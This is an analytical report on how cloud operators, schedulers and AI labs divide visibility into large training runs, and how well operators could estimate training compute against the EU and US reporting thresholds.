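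SkeletonHunter's test program also runs on the same server as the customer's software. This works on Alibaba's container service, where the operator manages the servers. On a bare-metal cluster, the operator would need the lab's permission to install the program but could still read port counters on its own switches.

Dong and colleagues' system, Aegis, shows the limits of diagnosing failures from outside. Its first version combined logs from switches, network cards and operating systems with the training program's error messages. It could diagnose 77% of failures while the machines stayed in service. For the rest, Alibaba had to take all the job's servers offline and test them.

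Alibaba then modified the communication library, the standard software that training programs use to exchange data. The new version counts how many exchanges each GPU has started and how many transfers it has completed. If one GPU hasn't started an exchange that all the others have joined, the fault is in its calculation. If it has started but can't finish, the fault is probably in the network. With these counts, the share of failures diagnosed in service rose to nearly 100%.

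Customers had to run Alibaba's version of the library but didn't have to change their own code. Dong and colleagues considered methods that reached further into customers' programs, but concluded that most customers would refuse them. One of the clusters they studied had roughly 10,000 GPUs, but the published results come from Alibaba's own model team because customers' figures are confidential. The researchers also found that 71% of failures with errors on many machines were unrelated to the network, so a burst of network errors is weak evidence of a network fault.

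*EROICA* (2026) looks further inside the training program, recording how its functions behave on every machine. It has run on clusters of about 100,000 GPUs for a year and a half and diagnosed 97.5% of the difficult performance problems it was used on. A lab that manages its own software could do the same, but its cluster operator would need the lab's help.

### What the traffic doesn't show

Like power readings, network records contain almost nothing about the training data, and they don't show the model's purpose or capabilities. A lab could replace half of its training text without changing the size or timing of any transfer.

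Some of the traffic also never reaches the switches that the operator watches, a growing problem as newer racks connect more chips directly. Nvidia's GB200 design links up to 72 chips this way, so all 64 chips of the worked example could be in one rack. The fabric would then carry only the gradient exchange, and no traffic on it would connect the 64 rings to one another.

LLMPrism's rule of merging groups on the same servers might not be enough in that case. With four chips to a server, each copy would occupy 16 servers, and the system could count one job as 16. An operator could probably correct this by comparing racks instead of servers. Management controllers may also report how much data passes over the links inside a rack, but a total for each chip doesn't show which chips it exchanged data with.

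### Jobs spread over several sites

Labs can also connect clusters in different places. The routing method that Araujo and colleagues describe has an extension for sending data between clusters. Oracle (2025) announced Zettascale10, which joins hundreds of thousands of GPUs across several data centers into one cluster, and described it as the fabric beneath the Abilene site. If one company operates all the sites, it can combine their records and analyze the job much as it would at a single site.

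It is harder when each site has its own operator. Suppose a lab trained the 100-billion-parameter model at two sites, one run by Oracle and the other by Microsoft. A sensible program would average the gradients within each site before exchanging them. Each site would still have to send the other about 200 GB per step, which averages 160 gigabits a second if a step takes ten seconds.

Oracle would see all the traffic on its own fabric, and could tell from it the step time and the number of chips taking part. It would also see a large, regular flow leaving the site, and the address or cable that flow used. If the site at the other end stopped working, Oracle's chips might stop too, which would be a strong sign that the two sites were running the same job.

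But Oracle would have no good way to tell how many chips the job was using at the other site. The gradients take up the same space whether 1,000 or 100,000 chips produced them, so the traffic between the sites depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the number of chips. If Oracle reported the job as it appeared at its own site, the report could understate the total number of chips many times over.

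The link between the sites would be less conspicuous if the lab's training method let each site work alone for 100 steps before exchanging results. Average traffic would then fall to 1.6 gigabits a second, which Oracle might not notice among ordinary copies of data and checkpoints. Oracle's chips could also keep working for a while after the other site failed.

A government could partly solve this problem by asking both operators for records that cover the same period and use synchronized clocks. If bursts of traffic left one site just as they arrived at the other, that would be good evidence that the sites shared a job, and the government could then add the two chip counts. But it would first have to know which operators to ask. The lab knows all its sites, while an operator may know only that data is going to an address it doesn't control.

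## Job schedulers and training code under the two operating models

Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud built tools that infer customers' jobs from network traffic. Whoever runs the job scheduler already has a list of jobs, because the scheduler can't assign nodes without one. The scheduler is the lowest layer of the cluster, starting from the power supply, at which individual jobs have names, owners and end dates.

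### What a scheduler records

Slurm is a free scheduler that many supercomputers and AI clusters use. It keeps an entry for every job. According to SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for the command that displays these entries, an entry can include

- the job's name and number, and the user and account it belongs to,
- the names of the nodes it ran on,
- when the user submitted it, when it started and when it ended,
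- how it ended, for example normally, by cancellation or because a node failed, and in that case which node,
- how often the scheduler restarted it, and
- the full command that submitted it and the directory it ran in.

Suppose an entry shows that a job started on 60 nodes on March 1 and ended on March 9, when node 17 failed. An official could look for a repair ticket for node 17 from March 9 and for a drop in the power readings of the other 59 nodes. If all three records match, the entry is unlikely to be false.

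The command can reveal more than the other fields because engineers often include the name of a settings file or a model in it. But engineers choose these names, so a lab that worries about secrecy can use code names.

The administrator decides how much Slurm records about each job. Slurm stores a job's script and environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) only if the administrator turns these options on. The script often contains the locations of the data and checkpoints. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* describes a minimal job record, with little more than the name, user, nodes, times and exit status. An administrator can hide one user's jobs from other users, but not from the administrator's own account. Administrators can also edit the database, so an official has to trust whoever runs the scheduler or compare the database with other records.

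Restarts can cause mistakes even if everyone is honest. When Slurm puts a failed job back in the queue, it resets the submission time, and its accounting command shows only the latest attempt by default. An official who asked for the default output would miss the earlier attempts. A separate option lists them all.

Kubernetes, the other common system, runs containers on large numbers of machines. Its unit is the pod, one or more containers that run together on one node. A large training job consists of many pods.

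Some companies run Slurm inside Kubernetes, and the two systems then hold different information. CoreWeave says that in its version, SUNK, each Slurm node is a pod that takes up one physical node. The pod can keep running while Slurm sends it one job after another. A company that managed only the Kubernetes layer would therefore see that 1,000 nodes were occupied, but might not be able to tell whether they were running one job or 50.

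The scheduler's job list can also be used to link readings from lower layers to individual jobs. Nvidia's monitoring software can sort chip readings by job if the scheduler supplies a record of which job is running on which chips. An analyst could do the same afterward by matching node names and times. On a lab-managed cluster, the operator may have the chip readings while the lab has the job list, so they would have to combine their records to get a power curve for one training run.

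### What the scheduler doesn't record

A scheduler can start a program without information about what the program does. The model's size, the number of chips per copy of the model and the step size are in the training code or its settings files. The scheduler's entry for a job might contain the name of the container, but not the code inside it.

Training data and checkpoints are in storage. A job's script may contain a folder name, and the storage system records the size and date of each file, but neither describes what the training text is about. The training program normally writes the loss to its own logs.

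Labs run evaluations to find out what a model can do, for example whether it can help someone break into computers. An evaluation may be a small job on a few nodes, possibly in a different data center from the one used for training. The scheduler could record that a job called "eval-12" ran on four nodes for an hour, but it would not record the model's score.

### A managed training service

Some cloud companies offer to run the whole job. The customer supplies a container, settings and the location of the data, and the cloud company starts the servers, runs the program and saves the finished model.

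Amazon's service of this kind is called SageMaker. AWS's *DescribeTrainingJob*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud business, lists what the service stores about each job. Besides the number and type of servers and the time of each stage, the list includes

- up to 100 hyperparameters, which are settings such as the step size,
- the address of the container,
- the locations of the training data, the checkpoints and the finished model, and
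- up to 40 final measurements, which could include the loss.

This record contains much more than Slurm's standard entry, but most of it depends on what the customer provides. The hyperparameters are free text, and an engineer can leave them blank and put the real values inside the container. Final measurements appear only if the training program reports them. The record is more complete for "serverless" jobs, in which Amazon also chooses the servers, because it has fields for the model the customer is adapting and the step training has reached.

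Amazon's HyperPod service is for longer jobs on a standing cluster. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now provides comprehensive observability for Restricted Instance Groups* (2026) announced that, for one type of server group, the customer's dashboard would automatically show logs of individual training steps, progress through the data and error messages. Logs of this kind usually include the loss, so here the cloud company's software collects information that stays inside the lab's program on most clusters.

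For other HyperPod clusters, AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod cluster metrics* lists metrics for faults, restarts and time spent on actual training, but these are off by default. The measurements go to the customer's own monitoring account. Amazon hosts that account, but hosting it doesn't by itself give Amazon's employees permission to read the data. HyperPod can also report how many chip hours each of the customer's teams used, with a history of up to 180 days, according to AWS's *Observability for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod cluster orchestrated by Amazon EKS*. An official asking about a training run from the previous year would therefore need reports that someone had saved.

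### An operator-run scheduler on reserved nodes

A lab can also reserve nodes for itself and let the operator run the software that manages them. CoreWeave's *About SUNK Self-Service* (last updated December 2, 2026) describes such a product. CoreWeave sets up and runs Slurm, including its database. The customer submits jobs, chooses their containers and looks after its own data.

CoreWeave also runs the underlying operating system, drivers and Kubernetes itself, according to its list of responsibilities. The customer decides when to install a new version, but CoreWeave replaces the old one when its support ends. If a customer changes a component that CoreWeave manages, CoreWeave's software changes it back.

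CoreWeave's staff can probably see the jobs on such a cluster. The company advertises a monitoring product that shows readings from the hardware, Kubernetes and Slurm jobs on one display, and it promises customers that "your view is our view". This is marketing about what customers can see, but it suggests that CoreWeave's engineers have access to the same readings.

The customer can also run Slurm itself on CoreWeave's Kubernetes, in a version called SUNK Standard. Slurm then keeps its job history in a database on the cluster by default, but the customer can use one elsewhere, according to CoreWeave's *How do I set up Slurm accounting for priority scheduling?*. Similarly, when customers run Slurm on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, the job database is part of their Slurm installation unless they move it, according to AWS.

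These clusters count as operator-managed because the operator runs the operating system, but the lab controls the list of jobs. A government that wanted job records from operators would need to ask who runs Slurm as well as whether the cluster is "managed". It also couldn't count on existing clusters being switched quickly, because CoreWeave doesn't support converting a SUNK Standard cluster to Self-Service.

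Google's documentation is the clearest about where the customer's cooperation is needed. Google Cloud's *Monitor Compute Engine instances and Slurm clusters* covers reserved servers with Nvidia chips. Google offers readings of each chip's power, temperature and activity, and of the traffic between groups of servers. For some newer servers, it also offers a count of the bytes through each switch port. When a server stops, Google writes a report, usually within an hour, and a final one within 72 hours. The report distinguishes a hardware failure from a shutdown by the customer, which would help an official find out why a training run ended.

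Operators often need the customer's help to take measurements from inside a job. Google can report how much time a job spends on productive work, such as forward and backward passes, but only if the customer sets this up. It can also look for stragglers, which are machines that slow down a job without crashing. On most of the supported servers, this works only if the customer runs a Google program that passes on data from the communication library. Alibaba Cloud needed the same kind of help from its customers to diagnose the remaining quarter of failures.

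### Bare metal and the lab's own scheduler

CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI is for bare metal, so OpenAI needs its own people to run the software. It advertises a *Software Engineer, Compute Infrastructure* job on a team that designs, schedules and operates the company's computing systems, from bare-metal automation to Kubernetes and storage. OpenAI also seeks engineers for the group that runs its largest training clusters, to automate the setup of bare-metal servers and expand Kubernetes across several data centers. OpenAI describes the aim as hiding the complexity of all those nodes. A third advertisement describes building the software image for new machines and connecting them to the right Kubernetes system so that they become available for work.

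OpenAI has its own staff for monitoring the hardware. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Hardware Health* describes a team that detects faults in chips, processors and networks across cloud providers and automates the response. Operators do some of this work too. But because the team works across providers, OpenAI can compare how often the same type of chip fails at different operators, which no single operator can do.

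The job advertisements and the CoreWeave contract together make it very likely that OpenAI runs its own scheduler on most of its large training clusters. The advertisements are imperfect evidence, because they describe what a company wants its employees to do and rarely mention a particular site. According to one, OpenAI manages both cloud and bare-metal servers, so the advertisements don't show which kind it has at Abilene.

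Anthropic describes its own role in similar terms. Its job advertisement for a *Senior Staff+ Software Engineer, Kubernetes Platform* describes a team responsible for the scheduler and the central Kubernetes software for hundreds of thousands of nodes, across several cloud providers and data centers. Another Anthropic advertisement, copied on a recruitment site, describes a team that prepares servers from all the major cloud companies and from Anthropic's own data centers, and builds software to diagnose and repair them automatically.

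Anthropic may use a mixed arrangement on some clusters. *Scaling AI Training and Inference Infrastructure with GKE Dynamic Slicing on TPUs* (2026), a summary by ZenML, which had no part in the project, describes Anthropic's work with Google on Google's managed Kubernetes service. The project concerned TPUs, Google's AI chips, which jobs use in connected groups called slices. Setting up a slice used to take 10 to 30 minutes and now takes 20 to 60 seconds, while recovering from a failure used to take hours and now takes two to five minutes.

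If the summary is right, Google's software assembles the slices on these clusters. Google would then know how many chips each slice has and when the slice changes, even if Anthropic decides which job runs on it. Google would know less than if it had a list of jobs, but more than an operator does with bare metal.

Meta's contract with CoreWeave allows either model, and gives Meta exclusive use of the equipment it reserves.

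### Sites that the lab designs

A lab can also take control of the lower layers by designing them, as OpenAI is doing at a site in Milam County, Texas, with a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that SB Energy, a SoftBank group company, would build and operate the data center, and that OpenAI had signed a lease. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy. The two companies also agreed to combine OpenAI's data center design with SB Energy's construction and energy experience on future projects.

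OpenAI had hoped to build the site itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, which draws on reporting by The Information. But lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy company, such as Oracle, signed the lease. SoftBank wanted to develop and own the site. They agreed that SoftBank's side would build and own the project while OpenAI controlled the design, including the arrangement of the cluster, the cooling, the racks and the power equipment. Tom's Hardware concludes that OpenAI has this authority at every campus it uses. That seems too broad, since Crusoe announced that it would design the first two buildings at Abilene.

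The designer affects what an outside company can observe by deciding where the power meters go and which switches can export traffic records. But SB Energy needs the drawings to build the site, so it should know how many racks each hall can hold and how much power each rack can draw. It could use these figures to estimate the maximum number of chips that would fit before any are installed.

After that, SB Energy may see less than Oracle does at Abilene. The announcement names SB Energy as the data center's operator but doesn't mention a cloud company that would run the servers. If OpenAI runs them itself, SB Energy would have the power and cooling readings, but OpenAI would have the inventory, firmware, fabric and scheduler. A government would then have no second source for anything beyond power and cooling. SB Energy also isn't a fully independent source, because OpenAI is both an investor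 in it and its tenant.

### The layers side by side

The table compares the two main operating models. The operator-managed columns assume that the operator runs both the operating system and the scheduler. Entries marked with a dagger (†) are inferred. The others are based on product documentation, contracts, technical papers or the companies' own descriptions.

| Layer | Operator-managed: who controls it | Operator-managed: who can observe it | Lab-managed: who controls it | Lab-managed: who can observe it |
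|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Operator or its landlord | Operator or landlord†, lab for the chips' power | Operator or its landlord | Operator or landlord†, lab for the chips' power |
| Servers and repairs | Operator | Operator and lab | Operator | Operator and lab |
| Firmware | Operator | Operator, lab in part† | Operator, perhaps with the lab's consent† | Operator, lab in part† |
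| Fabric | Operator | Operator and lab | Operator, sometimes with the lab | Operator at the switches, lab on the nodes |
| Operating system and drivers | Operator, while the lab chooses versions | Operator and lab† | Lab | Lab† |
| Scheduler | Operator, while the lab submits jobs | Operator and lab† | Lab | Lab† |
| Training code | Lab | Lab, operator if it uses its access to the nodes† | Lab | Lab† |
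| Data and checkpoints | Lab | Lab, operator for file sizes and perhaps contents† | Lab | Lab, storage company for amounts stored† |
| Evaluation results | Lab† | Lab† | Lab† | Lab† |

Control differs between the two models in only two rows of the table, the operating system and the scheduler, but this difference also affects what the operator could observe in the rows below them. Whoever administers a node's operating system can usually read the files and memory of programs running on it, unless confidential computing prevents this. CoreWeave tells customers of its managed service that it accesses their data only as needed for critical operations, which implies that it can access the data.

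On a lab-managed cluster, the operator would have to break into the lab's software to get the same information. A lab using an operator-managed cluster therefore relies partly on the operator's promises to protect its training code and data, while a lab that manages the cluster itself also has technical barriers.

### Why labs take over the software

Running a scheduler for a very large cluster requires a team of highly paid engineers. Anthropic offers up to £485,000 a year for one Kubernetes position. Labs that do this work themselves when they could leave it to an operator must have good reasons.

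Performance is the reason labs discuss most openly for running their own schedulers. Anthropic writes that it has reached a scale "where the defaults stop working". Its scheduler has to start a job on thousands of chips at once and place the parts that exchange the most data on chips that are close together. It also has to decide which jobs to interrupt when a more important one needs their chips. A lab can change its own scheduler whenever its researchers change how they train, while an operator's standard product has to suit many customers.

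Labs also rent from several companies. OpenAI, for example, uses Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave. If each operator supplied its own scheduler, the lab's researchers would have to learn several systems, and moving jobs between sites would be harder. With its own software on top, the lab can treat the sites as one pool and negotiate prices from a stronger position. Operators know this, and CoreWeave has begun to offer its version of Slurm for use on other companies' clouds.

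Secrecy is probably a third reason, although the advertisements don't mention it. The list of jobs would show when a lab started its next large model, how many chips it used, and how often the run failed. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent computing to labs and also develop their own models, so some companies that could see the list are competitors. The bans on reverse engineering and data retention in OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave suggest that OpenAI takes this risk seriously.

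### Why operators want to keep it

Operators argue that they can keep a cluster running better when they manage more of it. When a node on CoreWeave's managed service shows signs of a fault, CoreWeave's software stops the scheduler from putting new work on the node and replaces it. On bare metal, the operator might find the same fault but have to ask the lab to release the node.

CoreWeave's published figures are weak evidence that the operator should run the software. The company advertises "up to 96%" goodput, the share of computing time that goes to meaningful work, and elsewhere gives 90% as the industry average. This compares CoreWeave's best result with an average, and a lab with good engineers might do as well by itself. A real gain of six percentage points would be worth about $75 million a month on a contract like Anthropic's with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month.

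Operators also have a commercial interest in customers using their management software. CoreWeave includes this software in the price of its cloud, so it earns nothing from the software directly. But a customer whose engineers rely on the software has a harder time leaving, and an operator that only supplies working servers competes mostly on price. CoreWeave's move to sell its scheduler for other clouds makes leaving its cloud easier, though the customer would still depend on CoreWeave's software.

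### What both sides lose

Canini and colleagues argue that customers and operators both lose because neither can see the other's layer. For example, when a job starts, Nvidia's communication library chooses how the chips will exchange data. If the network becomes congested an hour later, that choice may be bad, but the operator cannot change it.

HarmonAIze, a proposed system, would divide decisions between the operator and the customer by speed. The operator would make the fast decisions within a single training step, such as which route or exchange method to use, under limits the customer had set beforehand. The customer would make the slow decisions, such as how many chips to use, and the operator would tell it about failures and free capacity.

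To show what cooperation could achieve, the HarmonAIze paper collects results from earlier research. These include costs 20% lower, data exchange 2.4 times as fast, and jobs that finish in 37% to 50% less time. In one case, the time between failures rose more than 22-fold, and the paper suggests that customers and operators could pursue a similar gain by collecting monitoring data together. The results come from separate systems under different conditions, so they shouldn't be added together, and the paper doesn't test HarmonAIze. Several also come from clouds or clusters that many users share. A lab with a dedicated cluster doesn't compete with other users for chips, so it would probably gain less.

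On dedicated clusters, information is still split between companies. In the Solar Open project, several companies had to combine their measurements to find out why a job took eight hours to start. The largest labs have instead taken on some of the operator's work. OpenAI, for example, helps design the fabric, monitors the hardware and runs the scheduler, so it can see most of the operator's layers as well as its own. This removes much of the waste that Canini and colleagues describe, but the operator still learns no more about the jobs.

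HarmonAIze would give the operator more information, since the operator would need to know at least roughly how a job communicates and how often it saves checkpoints. Canini and colleagues list privacy among the unsolved problems and suggest that the operator could send its own sensitive data only in summarized form. Labs could ask to summarize their data too. They would have another reason to be careful if governments began to demand records from operators, because anything a lab shared to speed up its training could end up with a regulator.

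## How much compute an operator can account for

An operator that doesn't run the scheduler can still work out the most computing its customer could have done, because it knows how many chips the customer had and for how long. This matters because some AI rules apply only to models whose training took more than a certain number of operations. An operation is one calculation, usually adding or multiplying two numbers.

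Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting. It covers how much computing a customer used on a particular cluster, for one job or several, but not what the jobs were for. They describe two methods, a theoretical budget based on the hardware the customer has reserved and an empirical estimate based on measurements of what that hardware did, such as chip utilization, power use or network traffic.

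### The most a customer could have done

In its simplest form, the theoretical budget is

C = N × H × t

Here N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and t is the time in seconds. No single job can use more than C operations, because a job can't use chips the customer didn't have or run them faster than their peak speed. The operator can calculate this limit without any information about the jobs.

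On a small cluster, the limit can rule out a very large training run. Epoch AI's figures for the first building at Abilene imply that one of the newer Nvidia chips there equals about 2.5 H100s. By that measure, the 504 chips of the Solar Open cluster equal about 1,280 H100s. Running at full speed for the 73 days covered by Lablup's logs, they could have done at most 1.6 × 10^25 operations. SK Telecom, which ran the cloud, could therefore have ruled out a run of 10^26 operations on that cluster in that period, but not the possibility that the lab did more of the training elsewhere.

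Training programs don't reach peak speed, because chips have to wait for data and for one another. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives a typical utilization of 20% to 60% of peak for language models. Multiplying the budget by an assumed utilization gives a more realistic figure, but it is no longer an upper limit. If an operator assumes 34% and the lab achieves 45%, the lab has done about a third more computing than the operator calculates.

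### The 10^26 threshold

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The European Union has a lower threshold, which is still in force. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations or of learning that it will. This duty falls on the developer, not the company that runs the cluster.

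How many chips does a run of 10^26 operations take? An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. At 34% utilization, over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), one chip does

989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations

Dividing 10^26 by this gives about 38,000 chips.

Heim and colleagues give a figure of around 60,000 H100s for the same threshold, duration and utilization. Their footnote doesn't include the peak speed they used, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. Changing any one of these assumptions would produce 60,000:

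- a run of about 57 days instead of 90,
- a utilization of about 22% instead of 34%, or
- a peak speed of about 630 trillion operations per second instead of 989 trillion.

A different number format is unlikely to explain the 60,000 figure, because an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers and the run would need only about 19,000 chips. The simplest explanation is probably that the figure assumes a 60-day run, which would need about 57,000 chips, or 60,000 after rounding. An official who used 60,000 chips as the cutoff for closer checks would overlook a cluster of 45,000 that could cross the threshold within 90 days.

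### The same calculation for Abilene

Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has the capacity of 1,019,000 H100s. At 989 trillion operations per second each and 34% utilization, the site would reach 10^26 operations in about 3.4 days.

However, Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines an H100-equivalent by the chip's 8-bit speed, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The 3.4-day result is therefore right only for training with 16-bit numbers, and it assumes that Abilene's newer chips also run at half speed in that format. With 8-bit numbers, the site would need about 1.7 days.

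| Utilization | Time to 10^26 operations, 16-bit | Time to 10^26 operations, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.7 days | 2.9 days |
| 34% | 3.4 days | 1.7 days |
| 60% | 1.9 days | 1.0 day |
| 100% (theoretical limit) | 1.1 days | 0.6 days |

The uncertainty about Abilene's last two buildings makes little difference. With only the six buildings Oracle has confirmed, the times at 34% utilization would be 4.5 and 2.3 days.

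Over 90 days, the full site could do about 5.3 × 10^27 8-bit operations at 34% utilization, or 53 times the threshold of 10^26. OpenAI could use that for a single run, for 53 runs that each just reach the threshold, or for experiments and user requests that stay far below it. A 90-day run that just reached the threshold would take up less than 4% of the site. It is therefore almost impossible to tell from the capacity of a site like Abilene which runs crossed the threshold, or how many did.

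The same executive order also set a rule based on capacity, which required companies to report clusters with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second. An operator can tell from its inventory alone whether a cluster exceeds that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's capacity is about 20 times the threshold.

An official who knows how many chips a very large run used can also be fairly confident that it crossed the threshold. OpenAI said that the GPT-6 Astra run used more than 100,000 GPUs. At 34% utilization, 100,000 chips like those in Abilene's first building would reach 10^26 operations in about a week with 8-bit numbers, or two weeks with 16-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues put the usual length of leading training runs at two to four months, so Astra almost certainly crossed the threshold. However, this conclusion depends on the chip count, which came from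 OpenAI.

### What each further record adds

Suppose a lab rents 100,000 H100s for 90 days and trains only with 16-bit numbers. The table shows how the estimate changes as an official gets more records.

| Record | What it shows | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation | The lab had 100,000 chips for 90 days | At most 7.7 × 10^26 operations for all jobs |
| Node assignments and repairs | On average, 95,000 chips were available | At most 7.3 × 10^26 for all jobs |
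| Utilization | The available chips averaged 30% of peak speed | About 2.2 × 10^26 for all jobs |
| Scheduler logs, with utilization for each job | One job used 50,000 chips for 40 days and another used 50,000 for 35 days, both at 36% | About 6.2 × 10^25 and 5.4 × 10^25 |
| The lab's training records | The second job continued from the first job's last checkpoint | About 1.15 × 10^26 for one model |

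The total after the third step is more than twice the threshold, but that doesn't mean that any run crossed it. Going by the scheduler's logs, neither of the two big jobs seems to have done so. Only the lab's records show that both jobs trained the same model, which did cross the threshold. On a lab-managed cluster, the operator would have the first two records and perhaps the third.

Operators already calculate some figures for individual customers. *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* (2026), a survey of 50 cloud providers, describes how the French company Scaleway reports emissions. When a customer has a physical server to itself, Scaleway attributes all of the server's energy use to that customer. An operator could attribute chip hours on a dedicated cluster the same way. But most of the carbon reports in the survey break emissions down only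 by type of service, not by job.

Utilization reduces the estimate the most, but the word can mean either the share of peak speed a chip reaches or the share of time it is running a program. Nvidia's basic utilization reading measures the second, and it was above 99% in the Solar Open run. An operator that put 99% into the formula when the chips reached only 34% of peak speed would overestimate the compute by a factor of almost three. The tensor-core readings from the management controllers should be a better guide, if the operator is allowed to collect them.

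An operator without utilization readings can estimate computing from power use, but computing doesn't rise in proportion to power. Meta estimated that cutting the GB200's power by a sixth reduced performance by only 5%. Someone who assumed both fell equally would underestimate the computing by about 12%. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators could reduce such errors by calibrating the estimate for each type of chip. Calibration would help less where a power-smoothing program adds useless calculations.

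Network traffic is most useful for deciding which chips to count as part of the same job. If an operator can tell from flow records that 50,000 chips are exchanging data, it can calculate an upper limit on that job's compute without the scheduler's logs. The limit would be too low if part of the job ran at another site.

### Number formats and repeated calculations

An operator that doesn't know the number format could misestimate compute by a factor of two. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers, counts every operation equally, whatever the format. A chip that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers at the same utilization therefore does twice as many countable operations in an hour, although the operator bills the same amount for chip hours.

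Sources disagree about which number format labs use. Erben and colleagues described 16-bit numbers as the industry standard in 2025, as far as companies had disclosed. Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers. When the format is unknown, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest one in use. This may overestimate total compute but is unlikely to miss a large run. Operators of Nvidia's DGX GB200 systems may not have to guess, since the management controllers list separate activity figures for several formats.

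Some of the operations that chips perform during training don't count toward the compute total. During the backward pass, a training program needs intermediate results from the forward pass. To save memory, engineers often discard these results and have the chips calculate them again. The Commission's guidelines leave this recomputation out of the total, as does the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers.

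The size of the effect follows from the usual formula for training compute. According to Erben and colleagues, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass about four. The total for training is therefore

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Repeating the entire forward pass would raise the six to eight. A chip's activity counters could then show a third more operations than the lab has to declare. A run that officially took 8 × 10^25 operations would look to the operator like one of 1.07 × 10^26, just over the American threshold.

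### Idle time, failures and abandoned models

Customers don't use all the time they pay for. Epoch AI says that the average power draw of AI data centers is typically 60% to 80% of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. An operator that applied a typical training utilization to every reserved hour would overestimate how much computation customers ran.

Hardware failures cause a smaller error. If the 17 failures in the Solar Open run came at random moments, each lost on average half of the two hours and 13 minutes of computing between checkpoints. That adds up to about 19 hours in 55 days, or 1.4%.

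Experiments and abandoned models are a much bigger problem. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on R&D compute with the cost of training the models they released. The final training runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to uses such as experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

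These are shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs could account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Even so, an operator that attributed all of a lab's development compute to its newest model could overestimate that model's training compute several times over.

Scheduler logs help only partly. A job that ran on 20,000 chips for a month and then stopped might have been a failed experiment that the lab need not count, or the first phase of a model that the lab finished later under another job name. The logs look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking where the last checkpoint went.

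### Reinforcement learning and generated text

Compute is hardest to account for in reinforcement learning, because much of it goes into generating text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it.

In an example from the Commission's guidelines, a model generates 100 samples of training data and the lab trains on the best ten. If the data isn't publicly accessible, the lab must count the compute used to generate all 100, including the 90 it discards. Suppose the same model generates the samples and trains on them, and all the samples are equally long. For each parameter and each token of a sample's length, generating the 100 samples takes 200 operations and training on the ten takes 60. Generation would then account for 77% of the countable operations.

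This makes a standard utilization figure unreliable. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main training phase and less for reinforcement learning. The main text of their article gives 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, but the appendix puts most of the range between 1% and 10%. If the true figure were 10%, an operator that assumed 34% would overestimate the computing done in reinforcement learning by a factor of more than three.

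Text generation and training can also run on different chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, describes systems in which one program generates text while another trains the model and sends updated parameters to the first. A scheduler might list these as two jobs. An official who counted only the training job in the example above would miss three quarters of the operations.

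Even with perfect measurements, the operator couldn't always tell which generated text counts without knowing what the lab did with it. The same model might use the same chips to write answers for paying users in the morning and training data in the afternoon. The Commission's guidelines exclude computing used to test a finished model or to generate data that anyone can access.

### Totals for customers and totals for models

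Operators could account for computing much more reliably if the rules applied to customers instead of models. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes such a system for American export controls. A cloud company would multiply the number of chips each customer uses by their peak speed, active time and utilization, check the result against the bills, and report the total twice a year. If it couldn't measure utilization, it could use a standard value or estimate it from power use.

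Avellar and Grunewald have in mind a possible limit on how much computing foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers. For that purpose, the operator doesn't need to know how the customer divided its computing among models. They expect this kind of auditing to be possible within about a year and rate its effectiveness as medium.

A rule about models would also fit operators' records better if it counted more of the work behind each model. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for counting everything a developer spends to produce a finished system, including discarded versions and any "teacher" model whose outputs the system learned from. Otherwise, they warn, developers could make a model look small by moving work into categories that don't count. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted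 $6 million budget leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to train it.

Under this approach, an operator would no longer need to separate failed experiments from successful ones. But a lab that develops several models at once would still have to divide shared research among them. Casper and colleagues would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, and an operator couldn't identify that work. They therefore want developers to submit itemized accounts that an auditor can check.

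Operators' records could help with that check. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a lab's declared total with estimates from other sources, and treating a more than tenfold difference as evidence that the lab has broken the rules. Honest estimates by different methods can differ by a factor of two, so the comparison would expose a lab that declared a tenth of its computing, but not one that declared 9 × 10^25 operations for a run of 1.1 × 10^26.

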